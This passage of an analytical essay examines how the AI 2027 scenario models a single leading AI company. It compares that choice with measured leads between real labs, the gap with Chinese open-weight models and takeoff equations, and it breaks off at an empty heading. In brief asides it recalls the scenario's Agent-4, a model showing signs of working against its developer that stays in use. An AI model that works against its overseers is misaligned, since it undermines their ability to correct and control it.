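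The comparison exaggerates the extra work. Kokotajlo and his co-authors explored many branches but published only two endings. A single path through a story with three labs contains 12 decisions instead of 4, which is three times the work, not 256 times. The writer can also group together paths that lead to the same result:

| What the writer keeps track of | Outcomes at each stage | Paths over four stages |
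|---|---|---|
| One lab's choice | 2 | 16 |
| Which of three labs race | 8 | 4,096 |
| How many of three labs race | 4 | 256 |
| Whether any of three labs races | 2 | 16 |

If one racing lab is enough to force the others to race, a scenario with three labs has no more paths than a scenario with one. But the racing path is more likely with three labs, because any of them could start the race.

*AI 2027* also has more actors than this argument allows. OpenBrain, DeepCent, the American and Chinese governments and Agent-4 all make choices that affect the story. If each of these five actors has two options at each of four stages, there are 2^20 possible paths, which is more than a million. *AI 2027* handles this by describing what seemed most plausible to its authors, and it could have included a second American company in the same way.

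The need for a manageable story explains why AI 2027 leaves some actors out, but not why it keeps DeepCent and reduces the American competitors to the background. The LessWrong commenter who defended OpenBrain against Gyges also found this choice striking. The choice assumes that one American company will soon pull so far ahead that its American competitors matter less than its Chinese ones. In the slowdown ending, the American competitors disappear almost completely because the President in effect shuts down the AGI projects of the five strongest and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain.

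One of the scenario's authors joined the discussion of *AGI Probably Not 2027* and wished that critics would write their own scenarios, so that readers could compare one scenario with another. The team had also planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. The challenge is reasonable, because a critic who thinks that several American companies would change the story can write that version and show where it differs.

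### Following the company where things happen first

Takeoff is a better reason to follow one company. The most important events in *AI 2027* are the arrivals of AI systems that can do more and more of AI research. The company with the best models gets these systems first and uses them to speed up its research, so its lead grows and its competitors' later actions matter less. If each of these steps is right, a writer who follows only the leader misses little.

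A competitor that stays six months behind OpenBrain ends up much further behind in its methods as AI speeds up research. With a progress multiplier of 1.5, six months equal nine months of algorithmic progress at the pace of human researchers. With a multiplier of 10, which OpenBrain reaches in June 2027, six months would equal five years.

But the leader's decisions often depend on its competitors. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 and Agent-3-mini in response to competitors' models. In September 2027, its leaders hesitate to stop using Agent-4 because DeepCent is only two months behind. To predict these decisions, a forecaster would need to know how far the competitors had progressed, even though OpenBrain makes all of them.

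*AI 2027* states how far the other developers have come but does not explain their progress. Readers cannot tell whether the American competitors could have released their systems in April instead of July, or why none of them held back. The timing matters to the plot because an earlier release might have led OpenBrain to announce AGI earlier.

A company can also do serious harm without leading. In the story, one of the models that match Agent-0 in early 2026 is free to download. CFG made powerful downloadable models one of its nine questions because it expected them to make large-scale misuse far more likely. The company that publishes such a model may be months behind the leader, and a story that covers only the leader's decisions would then leave out the decision to publish it.

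The argument also assumes that one company leads long enough to build up its advantage. If the lead changes every few weeks, the first company to automate one part of its research may not be the first to automate the next.

### Whether it matters which company leads

A writer might also follow one company because the companies are so similar that any of them would do. They train models in similar ways, compete for the same researchers and answer to the same government. If the dangers come from these shared conditions, the story would turn out the same whichever company it followed.

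Part of *AI 2027* fits this view. In May 2027, OpenBrain's employees still go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of the industry's secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Kokotajlo has also played down the importance of how many companies there are. Rodriguez, in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (2025), quotes him as imagining one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. He argues that about ten minds would then decide almost everything, and that nobody yet knows how to choose their values. On this view, whether the developers solve alignment matters far more than which of them is ahead.

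A defender of the scenario claimed that the story would make sense with another company in OpenBrain's place. Gyges disagreed in a later exchange about the essay, arguing that parts of the story would look very different if the leading company were Google, which would be more likely to use a vastly improved model internally and less likely to sell it directly to the public. Comparing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with OpenBrain helps settle the disagreement, because some steps in the plot depend on features that these companies do not share.

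Funding is the clearest difference. OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from outside investors, whereas Google can pay for AI research with its advertising income. OpenBrain's releases in early 2026 and July 2027 make sense for a company that needs customers and investors. Google could wait longer to release its systems, and the public would learn later what the newest ones can do. Dean's supplement removes this difference by leaving out Google's advertising income.

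The companies also focus on different products. OpenBrain builds its models primarily to speed up AI research. In this it resembles Anthropic, which emphasizes coding, more than OpenAI, which relied mainly on consumer subscriptions in 2025. A company with hundreds of millions of users must also use much of its compute to serve them, which leaves less for research.

The leading developer's size affects how plausible the theft of Agent-2 is. *AI 2027* describes OpenBrain's security in early 2026 as typical of a fast-growing technology company with about 3,000 employees. Google has well over 100,000. It probably has more experience defending itself against foreign governments, but also more employees whom a spy could recruit. The estimate that China could steal a model in February 2027 would need a new argument if Google were the leader.

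Safety policies are harder to compare. All three companies have published rules that call for stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. OpenAI has also published an essay whose author promises that the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". OpenBrain does the opposite in September 2027, when it keeps using Agent-4 despite signs that the model is working against it. But OpenAI would decide what "as needed" means, and a company under pressure might decide that it doesn't need to stop. CFG considered a future in which a leading company's own policy should force it to pause, and was very unsure whether the company would find a way to carry on.

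By October 2027 in the scenario, the company's own policy matters less because a committee of OpenBrain's leaders and government officials decides whether to keep using Agent-4. The officials might vote the same way whichever company had built it. The choice of company therefore matters less at the point where the story splits than in the earlier events that determine when it gets there.

If the companies are so similar, it is hard to see why one should be 3–9 months ahead. The others should catch up quickly if researchers and ideas move freely between companies, so a forecaster who keeps one company in front has to say how it differs from the rest. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain builds the largest data centres and bets early on automating its own research. Gyges objects that every major developer has trained its models heavily on code since 2023 and uses them as coding assistants, so automating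 research gives OpenBrain an advantage only if it does this better than everyone else.

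## Whether one company is clearly ahead

Reading OpenBrain as the leading company makes sense only while one real company is ahead, and *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain 3–9 months ahead of its American competitors. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), challenged that lead in April 2025 in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He praised the scenario and understood why it used a single company, but he saw OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others as notably different companies that were "largely within spitting distance of each other".

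Harms thought it very wrong to put the competitors three months or more behind. He would have objected even if the labs were very similar, because the race between them is a large part of what happens. When several labs are nearly tied, each has to decide how fast to go while watching the others, and a scenario with one company far ahead can leave out most of those decisions.

One of the scenario's authors, probably Kokotajlo, replied that the team kept the labs separate in its own tabletop exercises. Over the previous six months he had come to think the race was closer than he had realised, which he counted against the scenario. He still called a single leader a reasonable guess. If the labs were level only because OpenAI had faltered, he expected "regression to the mean" to give one company a lead of a couple of months again within a few years. That lead would still be shorter than the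 three-month low end of the scenario's range.

Ten months later, the AI Futures Project graded this part of the scenario and agreed with Harms about the size of the lead, estimating that the top American companies were 0–2 months apart.

### How long a model stays in first place

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models led the index, including Claude 3 Opus, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of the 17, at 98 days, and lost first place little more than a week before *AI 2027* came out.

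Epoch AI counted changes in the leading model, and OpenAI often replaced its own, so the lead passed between companies fewer than the 17 times reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Between June 2025 and June 2026, first place passed from o3-pro to GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and then GPT-5.5 Pro. Only two of these seven changes were between companies. Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and OpenAI took it back 23 days later and kept it for about six months.

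The website Globaia used Epoch AI's data to count how often the lead passed from one lab to another, and found 12 changes since GPT-4. Its count probably runs to about November 2026, judging by the top score it gives. If so, labs that took the lead after GPT-4 kept it for nearly three months on average.

A company's time in first place is still not the same as its lead, which is the time until another developer reaches the same level. The scores and release dates in Epoch AI's table of June 2026 are enough to work out the lead for each model that reached first place from GPT-5 onwards:

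| Leading model | Score | Release | First rival model to match it | Lead in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.0 | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 150.5 | 7 October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.4 | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 154.7 | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
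| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 155.9 | 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 157.9 | 5 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 161.3 | 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), at 161.0 | 47 |

The median lead is 56 days. Only GPT-5's lead reached the scenario's range of 3–9 months, and it barely did. So Harms was right that three months was too long, but for much of this period OpenAI did have roughly the lead of a couple of months that the reply to Harms had predicted.

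The prediction's reasoning is weaker than its result, because it depends on an estimate of a normal lead. The Decoder describes GPT-4 as an outlier when it was released. If its year-long lead was the exception, regression to the mean had already shortened leads by 2025.

These leads also depend on very small differences in score. Epoch AI treats even the smallest increase as a change at the top, though it notes that some of the differences are within its margin of error. It also recalculates old scores as it adds new tests. In a table with data to late May 2026, Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 points, which would have put Google in the lead for two weeks from 19 February. By June, the model's score was 155.1, too low for it ever to have led. Using the earlier scores would cut GPT-5.3 Codex's lead from 70 days to 14.

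ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI had ranked Claude Fable 5 first on its index, one point above GPT-5.5 Pro. That would be Anthropic's first lead on the index since 2024. But in the June table, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points. The margins of error run from about 158 to 170 for GPT-5.5 Pro and from about 158 to 169 for Fable 5, so the index doesn't show which company was ahead that month.

### The American companies in late 2026

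The race was even closer by autumn. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 23 October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 points, level with Claude Fable 5.1, which put Google closer to the frontier than it had been since February.

All three companies then released new flagship models within ten days of each other. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November and GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 26 November 2026) gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same model score, 174, and called them "neck and neck".

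Other measures do show a leader, though not always the same one. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 had passed Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines many tests. But in Anthropic's own results, Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable 5.2 on one test, AutomationBench, 53.9% to 51.4%. This supports the reader of the February grading who thought different companies were ahead in different areas and so doubted that any company was in the lead.

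Anthropic is expected to overtake OpenAI in revenue in 2026. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*, OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025, nearly three times as much as Anthropic. For 2026, Goldman Sachs, the main bank on Anthropic's stock-market listing, expects Anthropic to take in $53 billion, while OpenAI expects to take in $35 billion. These figures overstate Anthropic's lead because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud companies as revenue, whereas OpenAI subtracts the share its partners keep. Even so, a forecaster who used OpenAI's finances to represent the leader in 2025 would probably have to use Anthropic's in 2026.

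### Chinese developers and downloadable models

The scenario's figure of 3–9 months fits the gap between American and Chinese developers much better than the gap between American companies. Most estimates of the gap with China fall within that range, and in the scenario DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026.

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models were behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. Because scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times on random samples of the test results, and it counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the samples.

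The average lag was four months. It grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright. In its previous study, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, the average had been three months.

The average difference in score was 8 points. The top score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so 8 points correspond to a little over six months. This agrees with the stricter test. The four-month figure is shorter because it counts statistical ties in favor of open-weight models. Both figures may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on tests their developers can't see in advance.

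The lag also depends on which Chinese company a forecaster bases DeepCent on. Inc. Russia reported that NIST, the American standards agency, had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026. In Epoch AI's June table, V4 Pro has almost the same score as GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months before it. But Kimi K2.6, released by Moonshot, another Chinese company, in the same week as V4 Pro, was about five months behind by the same method.

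The gap was wider in hacking and computer security than the average for general ability. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

One estimate seems to contradict all of these. In October 2026, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that Chinese models trailed American ones by 3% on test scores, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. About a month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the leading Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 28%.

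Different models account for some of the contrast, but a percentage of a test score is also a poor measure of the distance between models. When a test becomes easy, good and very good models get nearly the same score. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of tests for every generation of models, because each test reflects the period when it was designed. Measuring the lag in months avoids part of this problem, since it depends on when an American model first did as well, but the test must still be hard enough to tell the two models apart.

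Another problem is that Artificial Analysis keeps changing its index. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, tried to avoid this by using one early version for every model from May 2024 to December 2026. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his work, most open-weight models were two to six months behind on the day of release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind at release but 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

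*AI 2027* suggests that DeepSeek's R1 was really more than a month behind OpenAI, and Raschka's figure of 130 days for the gap supports this.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

All these measurements use public models, but a company's real lead depends on what it has internally. Suppose company A reaches some level L months before company B. If A waits dA months before releasing its model and B waits dB months, the lead that outsiders see is

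L + dB − dA

If A is really two months ahead but waits four months, while B waits one, B appears to be a month ahead of A.

This happens in *AI 2027* in early 2026, when rivals' public systems match Agent-0 but OpenBrain is already using Agent-1. Someone who had only public test scores would have concluded that OpenBrain had no lead. In the real world, a company with a small public lead could therefore have a larger actual lead, but only if it holds its models back longer than its rivals do. For a four-month lead to look like one month, it would have to hold them back three months longer.

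The limited evidence from 2025 suggests that companies didn't wait that long. A reader of the February grading guessed that customers got the best coding models about a month after the developers' own staff. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5, and the reader doubted that the company was already using 4.6 when 4.5 came out. The reader admitted that this was speculation, and it concerns only one company.

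By late 2026 companies were restricting access to more of their models. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, only to vetted organisations and some business customers. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. Parekh wrote that insiders at both companies feared what their unreleased models could do. These fears don't show which company was ahead, because both companies had them, but they are a reason to trust public rankings less than a year before.

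### Whether automation widens the gap

Harms knew that the scenario predicted growing gaps between labs as the leader used its AI to speed up research, but he expected spillovers to keep working against this. Spillovers are the ways knowledge passes from one developer to another, and he mentioned researchers changing employers, conversations at parties, published results and espionage. He compared them to a slipstream, in which the vehicle in front makes travel easier for the one behind. He also pointed out that OpenAI had once been the clear front-runner and had lost that position.

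The argument that automation widens gaps leaves out something important. If the follower later builds an equally good model, it gets the same acceleration. Let x be a level of progress, and let vA(x) and vB(x) be the speeds at which companies A and B advance when each is at that level. If L is A's lead in calendar time, it changes as follows:

dL/dx = 1 / vB(x) − 1 / vA(x)

L stays the same when the two speeds are equal, however fast both companies are going. It grows only if B is slower than A was at the same level, for example because B has less compute for experiments, and it shrinks if B is faster.

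Suppose the next stage would take human researchers 12 months without AI help. Company A has a progress multiplier of 3 and needs four months. Company B has less compute and a multiplier of only 2, so it needs six months and falls another two months behind. But if B can copy half of A's results, the remaining work would take six months without AI help. B finishes it in three and gains a month on A.

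Which effect is stronger depends on how much the companies' compute differs and how well the leader keeps its secrets. In the scenario, OpenBrain's data centres tend to widen its lead, but the theft of Agent-2 cuts DeepCent's lag from about six months to two.

Between 2023 and 2026, leads became shorter as AI became more useful to programmers. GPT-4 stayed in front for almost a year, and no later model led for as long as 100 days. This favours Harms, but only weakly, because for most of that time AI's research speed-up multipliers were so close to 1 that compounding would have been hard to see. The AI Futures Project's estimate of the speed-up at the end of 2025 only about matched its original estimate for the spring of that year.

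Restrictions on Chinese companies provide a better test of spillovers. Some of these companies are widely believed to have relied on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, although several deny it. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware reported that the change could help push the Chinese lag from 3–6 months to an estimated nine. If the lag grows, access to American models was probably helping to keep it short. However, the American government tightened access to chips in the same period, which could also lengthen the lag.

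American companies have more ways to learn from one another. Their researchers can change employers without leaving the country, and Anthropic was started by a group who left OpenAI. Defences against distillation don't stop an employee from remembering which experiments failed. If companies restrict staff who know their secrets, as OpenBrain does with security clearances from May 2027, they would learn less from one another just when AI research was becoming fastest.

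### A lead in time and a lead in capability

Even if the lead in calendar time never grows, the difference between the companies' systems can. Suppose B always reaches each level two months after A. At any moment, A is ahead by whatever it achieved in the last two months:

gap in algorithmic progress = multiplier × lag

The unit is months of research at the pace people would manage without AI. The gap in overall progress is smaller, since Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* counts a tenfold speed-up in algorithms as only about a fivefold speed-up overall. If compute keeps growing at its normal rate, a constant lag of two months is worth:

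| Progress multiplier | Gap in algorithms alone | Gap in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months | 2 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 11 months |

The gap in algorithmic progress can grow even as the follower's lag gets shorter. If AI speeds up work on algorithms by a factor of 10, a two-week lag equals about five months of unaided work, more than twice the gap from a two-month lag without AI help.

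Epoch AI's index already shows a mild version of this effect. Epoch AI found that growth in the top score sped up by 90% in April 2024, from what must have been about 8 points a year to about 15. A company two months behind the frontier was therefore about 1.3 points behind before the change and about 2.5 after it.

Governments may draw different conclusions depending on which lead they look at. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington in late 2026 how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. None had a clear answer. An answer in months would have to specify how fast AI was improving, because a two-month lead at a multiplier of 10 is a far larger capability advantage than the same lead today.

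The scenario's figures for DeepCent fit a constant two-month lag surprisingly well. OpenBrain's multiplier is 10 in June 2027, and DeepCent's is 10 in August. DeepCent is also two months behind in February, just after the theft, and in September. In the spring, when OpenBrain's multiplier is 3 to 4, a two-month lag equals 6 to 8 months of unaided research. By August, after OpenBrain's multiplier has risen from 10 to 25, the same lag equals 20 to 50 months.

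## How one developer changes estimates of timelines

A forecast of dates depends on how far ahead the leading developer is, but more on the resources it can use. A company with a fifth of the world's AI compute should automate its research sooner than one with a twentieth, and a company that learns from its rivals should do so sooner than one that has to discover everything itself. Anyone who models a single developer therefore has to decide how much compute it has and whose discoveries it can use.

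### How takeoff models with one frontier work

Most of these models include the same loop. A developer uses compute to run experiments and to run AI systems that do research work, which modellers call AI labour. The experiments, AI labour and human staff together produce better algorithms and data. With better algorithms, the same training compute produces a more capable AI system, which the developer then uses for research, so the next round goes faster. The loop is held back because good ideas get harder to find and because experiments take time, however quickly an AI writes the code for them.

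In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the models behind *AI 2027*, a single "AGI project" goes through this loop in three stages. First it automates coding. The forecast for this stage extends METR's trend in the length of coding tasks, then adjusts it for changes in the growth of compute and staff and for AI's help along the way. Next, the project automates research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until its AI matches the best human researchers. In the third stage, the AI improves itself without human researchers. Progress can speed up by itself if research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. If it doesn't, the project may need much more compute to reach superintelligence.

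METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The median date in METR's model for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. To add a second company to either model, the modeller would have to specify that company's compute and staff, and what the two companies learn from each other.

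Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, fits the loop into one equation:

dF/dt = φ(F)(xK)^ε

- F is the capability of the lab's best system, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the lab has an AI that can do the engineering in machine-learning research. At 1 it has one that outperforms human scientists in every field.
- t is time in months, so dF/dt is the speed at which capability rises.
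- K is the lab's installed compute, which doubles every six months.
- x is the share of that compute that the lab spends on making its models more capable. Gan sets it at 50% for a lab going at full speed, with 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.
- ε is the elasticity, which determines how strongly research speed responds to compute. With ε = 0.5, a lab needs four times the compute to double its speed.
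- φ(F) is how productive research is when the lab's own models have capability F. Gan makes it ten times as high at F = 1 as at F = 0.

AI labour has no separate symbol because φ(F) already includes its effect. With these values, a lab that takes 18 months for the whole takeoff spends about 15 months on the first half of the scale and three on the second. Gan took the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and describes his numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. Eighteen months is at the slow end of the AI Futures Model's published medians for this stretch, which range from 9 to 18 months, but the model's 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

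### Whose compute and whose discoveries

In AI 2027, the leading company does its research on its own compute, which Dean expects to grow faster than the world's. He projects that the world's stock will grow 2.25-fold a year and the leader's share of it 1.5-fold, so the leader's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year. By December 2027 the leader would have about 40 times as much compute as at the end of 2024, with a factor of ten coming from growth in the world's stock and a factor of four from the leader's share rising from 5% to 20%.

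Dean's forecast also shifts the company's compute towards research. The share used for experiments rises from 4% in 2024 to 35% in the last quarter of 2027, while the company's average compute grows from the equivalent of 250,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 15 million. Compute for experiments therefore grows 525-fold, from the equivalent of 10,000 chips to 5.25 million. Dean calls this part of his work a best guess.

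In Dean's figures, the five largest American developers' share of the world's AI compute rises from 21% at the end of 2024 to 65% three years later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, so much of the concentration Dean projected had yet to happen when Epoch AI made its estimate. If it doesn't happen, the forecast gives OpenBrain too much compute and makes its research go too fast.

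It is harder to see where these forecasts account for rivals' discoveries. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how long humans alone would take to get from one milestone to the next, then calculate how much AI help would shorten that time. They guess that humans would need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. With AI help, progress speeds up from 5 to 25 times the human-only rate over this step, and their simulation gives a median of 0.3 years. Repeating the calculation for the later milestones, they reach superintelligence in about a year, without any increase in training compute.

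This calculation seems to combine figures for two different groups of people. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the human-only time as the time "humanity" would take, but they define the multiplier for "the leading AGI project". The wording may just be loose, but if it is literal, they have sped up the whole field's research by one company's multiplier.

Suppose that half of the advances the leader needs would normally come from outside. If the leader works five times as fast and everyone else works at the old speed, progress is (5 + 1) / 2 = 3 times as fast. Four years of human research then takes 16 months, compared with just under 10 if everyone worked five times as fast. The difference would be smaller if rivals soon had AI researchers of their own and the leader could still learn from them.

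In the AI Futures Model, the compute supply also belongs to one project, and the AI Futures Project does not list rivals' discoveries among the main influences on each stage. Those discoveries affect the forecast indirectly, because the model extends trends from years when companies learned a great deal from one another. A forecaster who extends those trends assumes that companies will keep doing so, even if the leader starts to guard its secrets.

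Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) is closer to the pooled reading. As the AI Futures Project describes it, the model splits AI software and hardware research into many tasks and forecasts how much more effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) AI needs to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. AI companies do little of the world's hardware research, so the model's frontier combines the work of AI developers with that of chip companies. With Davidson's original settings, the model gave 2040 for AGI. With newer data on compute and algorithms, it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

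*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson's later work with Houlden, published by Forethought, follows a single company more closely. It starts from AI that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much thinking as its human staff could do. If other companies get such systems at about the same time, a model of one company leaves out most of the new research.

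### Giving one lab the compute of three

Gan's equation shows how much an author gains by pooling compute. Let T₀ be the length of takeoff for one lab and T its length for a lab with n times the compute. Then

e^(γT) = 1 + (1/n)^ε (e^(γT₀) − 1)

where γ is the growth rate of research capacity, (xK)^ε. Gan writes this formula for a change in the research share x. But x and K enter the equation only as a product, so tripling the compute has the same effect as tripling the share.

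With ε = 0.5, compute doubles every six months and research capacity every twelve, so e^(γT) equals 2^(T/12). For one lab that takes 18 months, this is 2^1.5, or 2.83. Subtracting 1 gives 1.83, dividing by the square root of 3 gives 1.06, and adding 1 back gives 2.06. The merged lab finishes when 2^(T/12) reaches 2.06, which takes about 12.5 months.

Triple compute makes research 1.73 times as fast at any given date and capability. The merged lab still takes longer than 18 / 1.73 = 10.4 months because it reaches each stage earlier, when its compute has had less time to grow. The result also depends on ε, which Gan assumed. If ε were 0.25 and one lab still took 18 months, the merged lab would need about 14.5 months.

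This calculation leaves out several things that make pooling less valuable, such as duplicated work. If half of what each of the other two labs does repeats the first lab's work, the three together produce as much distinct work as two labs.

The three labs may also be learning from one another already. Suppose each lab's 18-month timeline depends on getting half the benefit of each rival's research. If the labs have equal compute, each one's research input is then worth two labs' compute, and a merger would raise it only to three labs' compute.

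Finally, a merger takes time because labs use different chips and software, and their staff have to agree on a plan. If the labs took six months to combine their work, progress during that time would be no faster than before the merger.

| Case | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| One lab alone | 18 months |
| Three labs' compute, with no losses | 12.5 months |
| Six months to merge, at the old speed | 13.9 months |
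| Half of the other labs' work is duplicate | 14.4 months |
| Each lab already gets half the benefit of its rivals' work | 15.8 months |

Gan gives each of his three labs its own frontier and its own chips rather than pooling their compute, and at full speed all three take 18 months. He also works out a case in which every lab publishes its findings immediately, so that all of them share one frontier. There he averages the labs' research shares instead of adding them, so three labs that each spend half their compute on research still take 18 months. He chose these units for a paper about incentives to race, and the result is not evidence that sharing discoveries fails to speed up research.

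### The first of several labs to arrive

Keeping the labs apart can also bring the forecast date forward. Suppose three labs each expect to reach a milestone on the same date, with a standard deviation of six months, and that their delays are independent and normally distributed. The first lab to arrive will probably be one that had good luck. On average it arrives earlier than the expected date by

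0.846 × σ × √(1 − ρ)

where σ is the standard deviation and ρ is the correlation between any two labs' dates. The number 0.846 is how far the lowest of three random draws from a standard normal distribution falls below the mean, on average. With σ = 6 and ρ = 0, the first arrival comes about five months before the average lab's.

Each of the three labs has a 16% chance of being at least six months early, and the chance that at least one of them is that early is 40%.

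Real labs' dates are correlated. The labs buy chips from the same suppliers, and if a method they all rely on stops working, they will all be late. With a correlation of 0.75, the first lab's average advantage halves to about two and a half months.

Growing compute also tends to bring labs' arrival dates closer together. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same research equation to a single lab and represents its rival only by a deadline, but the equation can also describe a follower. If two labs always have the same compute and the second begins takeoff a year after the first, the second starts with four times as much compute as the first had at that stage, so it finishes only about five months later.

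Leads between real companies roughly indicate the size of the effect. When three labs have equal prospects, the middle one arrives on the average date, so the expected gap between first and second equals the gap between first and average. From August 2025 to June 2026, the median lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index was 56 days. If automated research spreads in the same way, the first arrival would come about two months before the average of the top three labs, which suggests the correlation is high. Gaps between releases may be a poor guide to takeoff, though, because companies may use their best research systems only internally.

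The first-arrival effect is smaller when one company clearly leads. For example, suppose a leader and a rival have independent arrival dates, each with a standard deviation of six months. The rival brings the expected first arrival forward by 3.4 months if the two companies are level, but by only 1.2 months if its expected date is six months after the leader's. An author who follows only the leader therefore introduces little error when that company is far ahead.

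### Trend lines through several companies' records

In one of its two methods, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) takes METR's trend in task length, to which several companies contributed, and applies it to one "leading AGI company".

An invented year in which company B overtakes company A shows how far such a record can differ from either company's own progress:

| | Longest task in January | Longest task in December | Doublings |
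|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 60 minutes | 120 minutes | 1 |
| Company B | 30 minutes | 240 minutes | 3 |
| Record | 60 minutes | 240 minutes | 2 |

The record doubled every six months, A's result every twelve and B's every four. Over any period, the record grows at least as much as the result of the company that led at the start, and at most as much as the result of the company that led at the end. Next year's record will be above the trend if B stays ahead and keeps up its pace, but below it if B slows to A's pace and nobody else overtakes it.

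A past trend in records partly reflects how often challengers overtook the leader. *AI 2027* continues the trend even though OpenBrain's American rivals no longer overtake it in the scenario, so OpenBrain must also make all the progress that challengers used to make. It might do this with AI researchers and a growing share of the world's compute, but the trend alone is no reason to expect it to.

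The starting point also combines data from different companies. Lifland and Jurkovic begin with the 15-minute tasks that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 80% of the time, while Dean bases OpenBrain's compute on OpenAI. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the length of tasks that models can complete to double about every four and a half months at first, so a company whose best model managed tasks half as long would be about four and a half months behind. They also allow for unreleased models, with a median gap of 1.2 months between internal and public systems.

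The forecast's definition of a superhuman coder applies to a single company. Using 5% of its compute, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. One company could have the best model while another had enough chips to run that many agents. In that case, record task lengths could reach the required level before any company had a superhuman coder.

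The forecast needs a correction for first arrival only if the "leading" company means the one that leads today, because a rival could succeed sooner. If it means whichever company succeeds first, the forecast date is already the date of first arrival.

Extrapolations of revenue raise a similar problem. The AI Futures Project starts with one frontier company's revenue of about $20 billion in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold a year, which would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Starting with three companies of that size would bring the date forward by about nine months. Their combined revenue is the right figure for estimating when AI will make up most of the world economy, but estimating when a developer can afford a particular data centre requires that company's own revenue.

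### Investors, partners and customers

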